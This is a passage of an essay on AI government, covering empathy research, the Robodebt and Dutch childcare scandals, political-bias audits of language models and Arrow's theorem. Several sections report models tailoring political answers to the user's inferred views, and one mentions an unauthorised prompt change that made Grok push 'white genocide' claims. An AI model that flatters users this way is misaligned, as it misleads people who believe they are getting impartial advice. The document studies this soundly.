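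These are some of the best-known findings in the psychology of giving, but they may not be true in general. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. That attempt used hypothetical donations, and it is easy to be generous with imaginary money, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. An earlier meta-analysis estimated the advantage of a single identified victim at 0.10 standard deviations, which is tiny. Bloom's argument would still hold if the average effect were small, because governments respond to the occasional case that dominates the news rather than to average ones. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming that every voter gives twice as much weight to an identified victim.

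People sometimes give aid that isn't needed. Loewenstein and Small mention that Americans gave so much blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a large surplus went to waste, because the number of patients who needed it had not risen.

However, Small and colleagues concluded only that donors were inconsistent. There is no correct amount to give to a hungry child, so the researchers couldn't say whether donors gave the girl too much or the millions too little. They also suggested that sympathy for one victim distorts where the money goes but may bring in money that people would otherwise have kept.

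British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of theft and similar offences, many of them on the evidence of faulty accounting software. A judge found in 2019 that the software was unreliable, but Parliament did not quash the convictions until May 2024, less than five months after a television drama showed viewers what a few of the victims had gone through. The drama got ministers to act on facts that had been available for years.

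Bloom wants officials to replace affective empathy with what he calls rational compassion, meaning concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning about what will help the most. If he is right, a machine loses nothing by being unable to share the grief of Tom's widow, but it still needs some equivalent of compassion, or it will have no reason to help anybody.

### Whether machines escape the bias

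Language models can also show the spotlight effect, which a supporter of AI government might hope a machine would avoid. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, ran versions of the donation experiments on 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in almost 52,000 trials. Each model acted as an evaluator for a charity and could allocate up to $5. On average, the models favoured the named victim by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the estimate for people.

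The models varied widely around the average. Some models given the usual chatbot training showed an effect as large as 1.56, while some built for reasoning showed the opposite effect, by up to 0.85. Telling a model to think step by step nearly tripled the bias, from 0.15 to 0.41, which is surprising since calculation had reduced it in people. Only an instruction to reason as a utilitarian reliably removed it, and that instruction in effect gives the model a value premise. This is one researcher's preprint and the money was hypothetical, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But if a ministry used such a model to assess requests for aid, changing its supplier might change which kind of victim got help.

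The models' cognitive empathy may also be uneven. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told models to answer as a member of a particular group, described something that had happened to someone, and asked how strongly that person felt about it. The models gave higher estimates when the person belonged to their assigned group, whether the groups were racial, national or religious. Perhaps they were imitating human bias accurately, which would be useful in psychology research but very bad when deciding benefit claims.

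### How compassionate AI replies seem

Readers often find AI systems kinder than people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in all. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

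In the first experiment, the human replies came from the best five of ten volunteers, and the AI still scored higher, by 4.08 to 3.50. In the third, they came from trained volunteers on a Toronto crisis line, and the AI scored higher by 4.08 to 3.47. Its advantage was largest for accounts of painful experiences. Labelling the replies reduced the AI's lead over the crisis-line volunteers from 0.83 points to 0.38.

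Doctors fare even worse against chatbots. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, includes a study of 195 patient questions from an online forum. Clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, but only 4.6% of the physicians' answers. Seven of the eight studies in the review that measured empathy found the chatbot at least as empathetic as the doctors. However, doctors who answer strangers' questions between appointments will be brief, and chatbots don't face that time pressure.

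Other research found that the believed source of a reply makes a bigger difference. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) gave more than 6,000 people replies written by an AI, but told some of them that a person had written theirs. People who thought the replies came from a person found them more empathic, supportive and authentic. This effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than understanding. Participants also felt less supported if they suspected that a human correspondent had used AI. When they wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a person.

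The two sets of results are compatible. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and the AI's were better at expressing compassion. Rubin and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the supposed author. Together, the results suggest that people like what an AI writes but discount it when they remember that probably nobody means it. The raters in the first set were reading about other people's troubles, and someone in a crisis of their own might react differently.

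These ratings cannot show whether the system feels anything. Moving words don't require feeling, since a speechwriter can write a moving eulogy for a man he never met. A chatbot's training also favours answers that people rate highly, so it would be rated highly for warmth whether or not it felt anything. Research on the inside of models is a little more informative. Raiyan cites work by Anthropic that found internal patterns resembling fear, distress and calm, and showed that they affect what a model does. These patterns may serve some of the functions that emotions serve in people, but it is not known whether the model experiences them.

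The ratings also leave out what happens to the person afterwards, which matters most in politics. A chatbot could write a beautiful letter to a disabled man explaining why he has lost his allowance. If the decision was wrong, the letter may make matters worse by discouraging him from appealing.

### Whether a decision needs the feeling

Affective empathy may help an official by interrupting her when a file seems to be in order, much as pain interrupts whatever a person is thinking about. People born unable to feel pain know that stoves burn, but many still burn themselves, because knowledge only helps someone who is thinking of it at the time. It might be enough for a decision-maker to detect what a feeling would have detected. For example, a program could be built to stop and call for a person whenever its forecast of deaths passed a limit or complaints suddenly doubled. But this works only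 for harms that somebody has foreseen.

People can weigh how bad an experience is without having had it by asking those who have, as health ministers do when they make decisions about childbirth without having given birth. Imagination can also mislead. Jason Riis and colleagues found in 2005 that kidney patients on dialysis were in about as good a mood as healthy people, who had expected them to be much more miserable. A minister who relied on imagining life on dialysis would get it wrong, while a program given a thousand patients' diaries might get it right. The diaries wouldn't settle how much one patient's misery should count against another's life, but affective empathy doesn't settle that reliably either.

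A machine can act without feeling anything, but it may disregard whatever its objective or training leaves out. A compassionate official will worry about harms to the valley's residents that nobody told her to consider, whereas a program whose formula counts only deaths and journey times will leave out loneliness until somebody adds it. A language model is less rigid because it has learned a broad sense of what hurts people, but its developers still have to make sure that this sense affects its decisions and not just what it writes.

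For people to feel heard, it seems to matter that the listener actually feels empathy, or at least that they believe the listener does. A person could listen to the valley's residents while a machine decides, but the residents will soon notice if that person has no power to change anything.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when officials apply a rule without regard to the person. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the trade publication Mortgage Business, the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each.

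Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and the payment falls as income rises. The tax office has only each person's total income over a longer period, often the whole year. The program spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from the person's reports as a sign of overpayment.

Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. The program divides her income for the year, A$15,600, by 26 and treats her as having earned A$600 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the program calculates that she was overpaid by A$250 in each fortnight on benefits, and sends her a bill for A$3,250. She owes nothing,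 but to prove it she might have to find payslips from years earlier, since the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11.

Anybody who had worked irregular shifts could have seen the flaw in Robodebt, and so could anybody who checked the arithmetic. The harm went well beyond money. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

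Responsibility for the scheme lay with people rather than the computer. A government department thought it up, a minister put it forward to save money, and people kept it going even as a tribunal struck down income averaging in case after case. In the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal. The officials involved were all capable of empathy, but they lacked a reason to use it, since they rarely met the people who got the letters and their ministers wanted savings.

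The government had already been warned about the problem through complaints and tribunal decisions, so the failure wasn't mainly one of detection, and an AI adviser that read every complaint would only have repeated the warning. Whether an AI technocracy would have done better depends on its goal. An AI told to recover as much money as possible might have done exactly the same thing faster, while one told to collect only debts that people really owed would have had to reject income averaging at the start. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends designing policies around the people they are meant to serve, advice that the human officials had apparently needed.

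### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters, according to early official estimates, and the compensation scheme has since recognised many more. Most of the cases date from 2005 to 2019. The parents had claimed a childcare allowance, which required them to pay part of the bill themselves and keep proof of payment.

The damage came mostly from an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in allowance, had to contribute €1,000 of her own, and could prove that she had paid only €900. The authority demanded the whole €10,000 back, rather than a share to match the missing €100. If it also labelled her deliberately or grossly negligent, it refused her an ordinary repayment plan. Families lost their homes over missing signatures and small arithmetic errors.

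A program helped choose whom to check by giving each claim a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score. The program had no hostility to foreigners, but that didn't help the parents it selected.

People were responsible for the rest. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors ignored the memo. In 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month.

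Defenders of empathy can fairly point to Palmen, who saw what was happening and objected. But emotion also helped cause the crackdown. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians into the country to register for benefits and then taking them home again. Viewers were furious, and politicians competed to sound tough on fraud. Small and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are angrier with an identified wrongdoer than with an unidentified one. The public could identify the Bulgarians but not yet the parents who would suffer from the crackdown, so people felt anger about the fraud and no sympathy for the parents.

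The Dutch parliament has since allowed the authority to reclaim money in proportion to the error and to make exceptions for hardship. A program could apply the proportional rule, under which the mother would have owed closer to €1,000 than €10,000. The hardship exception is harder for a program to apply because, like the council's "compassionate grounds", it relies on someone recognising a case the drafters never thought of.

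## What political values current AI systems carry, and who sets them

A language model might be better than a fixed rule at recognising hardship that nobody foresaw. But the officials who relied on it would depend on whatever idea of hardship it learned in training. The objection's fourth claim is that some person or company put such ideas into the system or let them in. This is true of today's models, although it is often hard to find out who was responsible for a particular idea.

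### How values get into a model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the government should cap rents. The answer depends on choices that people make at six points.

1. The developer's engineers choose the training text. If it includes a lot of economics, the model will often meet the argument that caps reduce the supply of housing. If it includes a lot of tenants' forums, the model will meet more stories about eviction. The people who wrote the text influence the model too, mostly without knowing it.
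2. The developer's staff and contractors write sample questions with good answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, notes that a model can learn to follow instructions from as few as 1,000 such examples. If the writers habitually list both sides, the model may do so on topics that none of the examples covered.
3. Raters judge the model's answers, and further training follows their preferences. The developer hires the raters and writes their instructions, but their own tastes matter as well. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models learn to agree with users. Developers now also use other AI models as raters.
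4. The developer writes principles for the model's behaviour. These determine, for example, whether the model should treat rent caps as a question with a right answer or as a matter of opinion. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution.
5. The operator, meaning the company or public body that offers the service, writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A tenants' union could tell a model to argue for rent caps, and a landlords' association could tell the same model to argue against them.
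6. The developer or the operator may add filters, which are separate programs that block some questions or change some answers. A government can require filters by law.

Developers disclose only part of this process, so, as Timoneda points out, outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given answer. Comparisons of models before and after the later stages of training suggest that these stages tend to increase a liberal lean, but they don't show whether the examples, the raters or the written principles cause the increase.

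If a housing ministry used a commercial model to set rents, it would write the system prompt and perhaps add filters, but it would have had no say in the text, examples or raters used to train the model.

### What the newest tests find

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot set-ups from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to +5 for their effect on the long-term flourishing of the American population. The test ran for 30 days in September and October 2026. All five set-ups ranked the administrations in the same order. The average score was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. When two chatbots judged the same action on the same day, they disagreed about whether it was good or bad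 about 4% of the time.

Some readers will see bias in these scores, and others will think the chatbots judged correctly. The experiment can't show who is right, because there is no agreed record of how much each action helped or harmed the country, and many effects are still to come. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. One of the Claude models also helped choose the 40 actions. But if an AI system with these views governed the United States, it would probably reverse much of what Trump's voters had chosen, even though it had nothing to gain.

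Timoneda used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems to study whether the systems change their answers to suit the user. In the conversations about abortion, the users were identical except for the views they revealed in the first few messages. Each then asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

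| System | Share of answers that were refusals | Average position, from the lowest-scoring group of users to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone. It told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, giving some a liberal answer and others a conservative one. It refused everyone else 97% of the time.

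The systems could take sides, since all six readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position whatever the user thought. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

A single average score would hide most of this. A model that answers 9 to liberals and 1 to conservatives averages 5, as does a model that answers 5 to everyone. Most of the systems usually refused to answer, so some of the results depend on few answers, and Claude gave only 65. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also served as the two judges, although the main results were the same with either judge alone.

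Naming the asker's party can also change a model's answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker was "a conservative Republican" and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

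Törnberg and Schimmel think the models' answers may reflect a guess about who is asking. When asked to describe the unnamed questioner, the models mostly answered a researcher, a pollster or an academic. They also predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the Democratic answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's reports about itself may not reflect what drives its answers. Either way, anyone who asks without an introduction will usually get left-leaning answers.

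Test results differ on which side models accommodate more. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved much further towards Republicans, perhaps because they started on the left and had little room to move left. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, most systems leaned towards liberal users more readily than towards conservative ones. But plenty of evidence shows that models accommodate users in general. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that Brazilian researchers found all 21 models they tested shifted towards the user's bias.

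This is a problem even for the modest proposal of an AI adviser, which would usually have information about its minister's party. It might advise one minister to close the valley hospital and her successor to keep it open, and each would think their own view had impartial support.

### Why questionnaires give unstable results

Many studies of political slant use the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. Models usually score as left-wing and libertarian. Timoneda cites a finding that 25 of 26 models did. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models, which only the developer can run or alter, scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models that anyone can download.

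Critics object that the questionnaire's format partly determines the answers. A model that would normally explain both sides of a tax increase has to choose "agree" or "disagree", and the order of the options may affect its choice. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models 300 versions of the test, varying the language, the instructions, the order of the options and other features. Most models were left-wing and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the results.

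People also rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires. *IssueBench* (2025) notes that the positions models take in multiple-choice tests often differ from those they take in ordinary writing. As an alternative, it offers about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help.

How a model would decide on actual laws matters most for government. Timoneda cites Barmettler's finding that most models lean left on questionnaires but vote like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) proposes comparing the votes that models predict with the recorded votes of members of parliament.

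The chatbots Vasilyev tested looked much more consistent, but Vasilyev varied only the order of the items, not the wording of the instructions. Even so, one action, the reshaping of the federal judiciary, received every score from −5 to +5.

Another approach is to ask readers to judge. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to assess the slant of paired answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Stanford GSB, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both perceived a slant towards the Democrats, and that a short instruction to be neutral reduced it. The method measures perception, and readers may see an unwelcome fact as slanted. But because Democrats also saw the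 slant, the result is harder to dismiss as Republican irritation.

### Whether models share their makers' politics

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for political values in 19 models without asking the models for their opinions. They had the models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourably each description portrayed the figure.

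Models from different countries differed greatly. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models working in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty.

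The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not investigate what caused the differences, and the same model gave different assessments in different languages, so the text available in each language probably explains some of the differences. The results also do not always match what the companies say about themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out close to Grok, which xAI's leadership has presented as the alternative to assistants it considers too "woke".

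A model's slant also depends on which country's politics it is compared with. Sweden is generally further left than the United States on tax and welfare, so an answer that sounds left-wing to an American may sound ordinary to a Swede. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six chatbots before the 2026 Swedish election. GPT usually wrote balanced or ambivalent text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often supported one side. Grok differed from the other systems on several statements about migration, crime and gender, and was the only one whose answers were equally close to the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates.

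### Developers' tests of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test of political bias that includes their own models. The results warrant some caution because each company chose the questions, defined bias and used one of its own models as the main grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. The grader checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), two older models scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on calm questions and worse on angry ones, especially angry liberal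 ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, homework and code, so most of those answers aren't about politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased under this estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested AI models with 1,350 pairs of requests. One request might ask for help defending a Democratic health policy, and the other for help defending a Republican one. A model counted as even-handed if it helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

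Anthropic's models did not come first, which is mildly reassuring about the fairness of its test. But they had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. When GPT-5 graded the answers in place of Claude, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

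Anthropic reported that its models refused 3% and 5% of requests, whereas Timoneda found that a later Claude model refused 92% of the time when asked about abortion. These figures are compatible because Anthropic mostly asked for help with a task and counted a refusal when the model did not help. Timoneda asked for the model's own view, and counted an answer that gave both sides as a refusal.

How politically neutral Gemini appears depends heavily on the test. It stood out among American models for favouring progressive values in Buyl and colleagues' study. But Americans who rated answers for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw Google's models as the most neutral, and Gemini scored highest on Anthropic's test. The studies used different versions of Gemini, so it may have changed. They also measured different things, and a model can write equally good essays for both parties but still describe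 progressive politicians more warmly.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Anyone who wants to build a neutral system needs to know what neutrality would consist of. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that complete neutrality can't be achieved, for several reasons:

- Neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position.
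- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the effects of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
- The data and the raters have biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

These reasons vary in strength. The first shows that neutrality isn't free of values, but a referee who believes in fair play can still treat two football teams equally. Fisher and colleagues concede that a more limited neutrality may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. The point about intentions applies better to ministers than to software, because a tester can swap the parties' names and rerun a model's decision thousands of times, which is impossible with a minister's. The argument about inaction is the most serious for government, because a government's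 failure to act can affect people as much as a new law.

Fisher and colleagues still think that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and suggest eight ways to do it.

| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | The user may go without information she needs |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts instead of an answer | Stating the current budget may seem to endorse it |
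| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It answers and labels the bias | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats every user and similar topics alike | It ignores individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own outlook | It may reinforce the user's biases |
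| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings compete | Some of them may spread falsehoods |

Some of these conflict. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion come fairly close to reflective neutrality and clearly fail uniform neutrality.

Pluralism also requires someone to decide which questions have more than one side. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers, but the model presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Many people would consider that a failure on a question about slavery or torture, but perhaps reasonable on one about paid holidays, which the Declaration also lists as a right.

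Most of the eight methods suit a system that talks to people better than one that governs them. A government can't mirror each citizen's outlook when it sets a single rate of income tax. Offering several chatbots with different views lets people compare them, but everyone has to obey the same tax law. An AI government could still treat people alike whatever their politics and publish its known biases, which would be valuable, but it would still have to choose a tax rate.

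### One decision about abortion

Suppose national law permits abortion up to 20 weeks but lets each health authority decide whether its hospitals offer it. An authority asks an AI system to decide for the city hospital, which has never offered abortions.

If the system refuses to decide whether a hospital should offer abortions, the hospital's current policy stays in place. This favours whoever won the previous argument, because refusing has the same effect as saying no if the hospital doesn't offer abortions, and as saying yes if it does.

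The system could try to give a balanced account of abortion, as an adviser could of Sunday opening. But many opponents of abortion think it kills a child, and many supporters of legal abortion think it is a basic right. Both groups may object to being told that reasonable people differ on it, much as most people would object to a balanced account of slavery.

A system that has to decide could offer a compromise, such as allowing abortion up to the halfway point. But halfway to the legal limit is 10 weeks, while halfway through a full-term pregnancy is 20. Someone who believes that life begins at conception will reject both limits, and neither will help a woman who learns at 21 weeks that the fetus has a fatal condition.

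Following the majority also requires choices. Most people in the city may want the service while most people in the valley oppose it, so the result can depend on whom the system counts. It can also depend on the question asked, because someone who thinks abortion should be legal may still oppose it at 18 weeks. Following the majority is also a political position, because people on both sides believe that a fundamental right is at stake, either the fetus's or the woman's, and that a majority has no authority to vote it away.

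### What the developers decide

Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has trained Claude models on character traits that include political restraint. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving an opinion. Claude's high refusal rate in Timoneda's experiment is therefore largely what its developer intended. These traits do not explain why strongly conservative users got an opinion much more often than anyone else.

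The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Timoneda, includes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". GPT-5.5 followed the second by answering nearly everyone who asked about abortion. Whether it followed the first depends on what counts as an agenda, because it had no fixed position to promote but gave liberals and conservatives different answers. According to Timoneda, neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of even-handedness explains what a model should do once it has inferred a user's politics.

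xAI has been more open about wanting to change its model's politics. By Timoneda's account, the company promised in 2023 to make Grok more neutral after an early test found that it leaned left, and by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. Timoneda's comparison of two releases found that Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion, as Grok 3 had, but still accommodated conservatives.

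A system prompt can change a model's behaviour much faster than training can. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation.

During the month of Vasilyev's experiment, smaller changes to three of the services shifted the chatbots' judgements but left little or no trace on the screen. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave different scores on the same six days that it gave a later cut-off date for its knowledge. A health authority that used such a service to rank hospitals for closure could get a different ranking on a different day.

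Developers have some claim to choose a chatbot's values. They build it and are responsible for its faults, and a user who dislikes Grok can switch to another chatbot. Fisher and colleagues also point out that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers companies. These arguments are much weaker when an AI system governs, because citizens who dislike its tax rules can't switch to another system. Citizens also didn't elect the staff who write a developer's principles.

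A state that buys a model can change some of the values it expresses. Anthropic says that customers who build on Claude may have it reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Whoever runs the service for a government, as Albania's technology agency does for Diella, could therefore write instructions that favour the ruling party.

### What governments demand

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require model output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity, as Timoneda reports. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that concern transparency and large-scale risks rather than political opinions.

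In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 against "woke AI" directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and procurement guidance followed. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, but it gives developers that want government contracts a good reason to pay attention. When Anthropic published its test that November, Fortune (2025) placed it in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign.

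Somebody still has to define "ideologically neutral". The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, but many supporters of such programmes regard them as ordinary fairness. A later government of the other party could keep the word "neutral" and draw up a different list of ideologies to exclude. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the study of perceived slant, criticised the administration for demanding AI "free from ideological bias" without guidance on how to define or measure such bias, and warned of a slide into censorship.

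Buyl and colleagues similarly warn that rules enforcing neutrality are open to political abuse because the idea is poorly defined. They would rather governments required developers to disclose the choices that affect a model's values and prevented any one model from dominating. Disclosure would be useful under AI technocracy too. Competition would help less, since a country can have many chatbots but would probably let only one system decide which hospitals to close.

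Voters can remove an elected government, so it has a better claim than a company to set the values of a system that makes public decisions. But it also has a stake in those decisions. A ruling party that writes the definition of neutrality can treat its own views as common sense and its opponents' views as ideology, perhaps sincerely. The system would apply that definition to everyone, including the opposition. Some developers have tried asking members of the public to help write a model's principles, so that neither the company nor the ruling party would decide them alone.

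## Whether the public could supply the values

If neither a company nor a ruling party should choose an AI government's values alone, the obvious alternative is to let everyone choose them. Citizens could vote on how much a death in the valley should count, and the system would follow the result. This requires aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences or judgements into one ranking or decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation, shows that this is harder than it seems.

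### When the majority goes round in a circle

Suppose the town with the grant can now spend it on a hospital, a school or a bypass, and three residents rank the options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Hospital | School | Bypass |
| Owen | School | Bypass | Hospital |
| Ruth | Bypass | Hospital | School |

Suppose three residents are choosing between a hospital, a school and a bypass. Maya and Ruth prefer the hospital to the school, Maya and Owen prefer the school to the bypass, and Owen and Ruth prefer the bypass to the hospital. The majority's preferences are circular, even though each resident's are consistent. An AI told to do what most people want can't do it, because whichever project it builds, two of the three residents would have preferred the same alternative.

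Voting in rounds only hides the problem. If the residents first choose between the hospital and the school, the hospital wins, then loses to the bypass. If they start with the school and the bypass, the school wins, then loses to the hospital. Whichever option enters last wins, so the person who sets the order can pick the result.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce a single ranking for the whole society. He wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

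- It works whatever rankings people hand in.
- It ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the final ranking.
- It decides between two options only from how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Arrow proved that any rule meeting all four conditions makes one person a dictator. Whenever that person prefers one option to another, the final ranking places the preferred option higher, even if everyone else disagrees.

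The three residents are enough to show most of the reason. If the rule treats all the residents alike and all the options alike, then by the fourth condition a two-to-one split must always have the same effect: the two win, the one wins, or the options tie. The votes in the table produce a circle if the two win, and the same circle backwards if the one wins. A tie fails too if, for example, Maya still ranks hospital, school, bypass, while Owen now ranks hospital, bypass, school, and Ruth ranks school, hospital, bypass. The residents then split two to one between the hospital and the school, and between the school and the bypass, so both pairs tie, and the hospital must therefore tie with the bypass. Yet all three residents prefer the hospital to the bypass, so by the third condition it must rank higher. Arrow's full proof shows that treating people or options unequally doesn't help, unless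 the rule makes somebody a dictator.

Majority voting works well between two options. With three or more, every method breaks one of the theorem's conditions for some possible set of votes, but a real electorate may never cast those votes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that democracy is impossible or that election results are meaningless, as people sometimes assume. It applies to a parliament as much as to a machine, and it means that the data will not always contain a single "will of the people" for a computer to find, however powerful the computer is.

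### Why every way out involves a value choice

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws the general lesson that a society that wants no dictators has to weaken the fourth condition. Many voting methods do this, and they can give different results. The paper includes an example with 23 voters, adapted here as a vote on the grant.

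| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hospital | School | Bypass |
| 4 | Hospital | Bypass | School |
| 9 | School | Bypass | Hospital |
| 4 | Bypass | Hospital | School |
| 2 | Bypass | School | Hospital |

- **Instant runoff** eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. That is the bypass, with six. Four of its supporters move to the hospital and two to the school, so the hospital wins by 12 to 11.
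- **The Borda count** gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second. The bypass wins with 25 points, against 24 for the school and 20 for the hospital.
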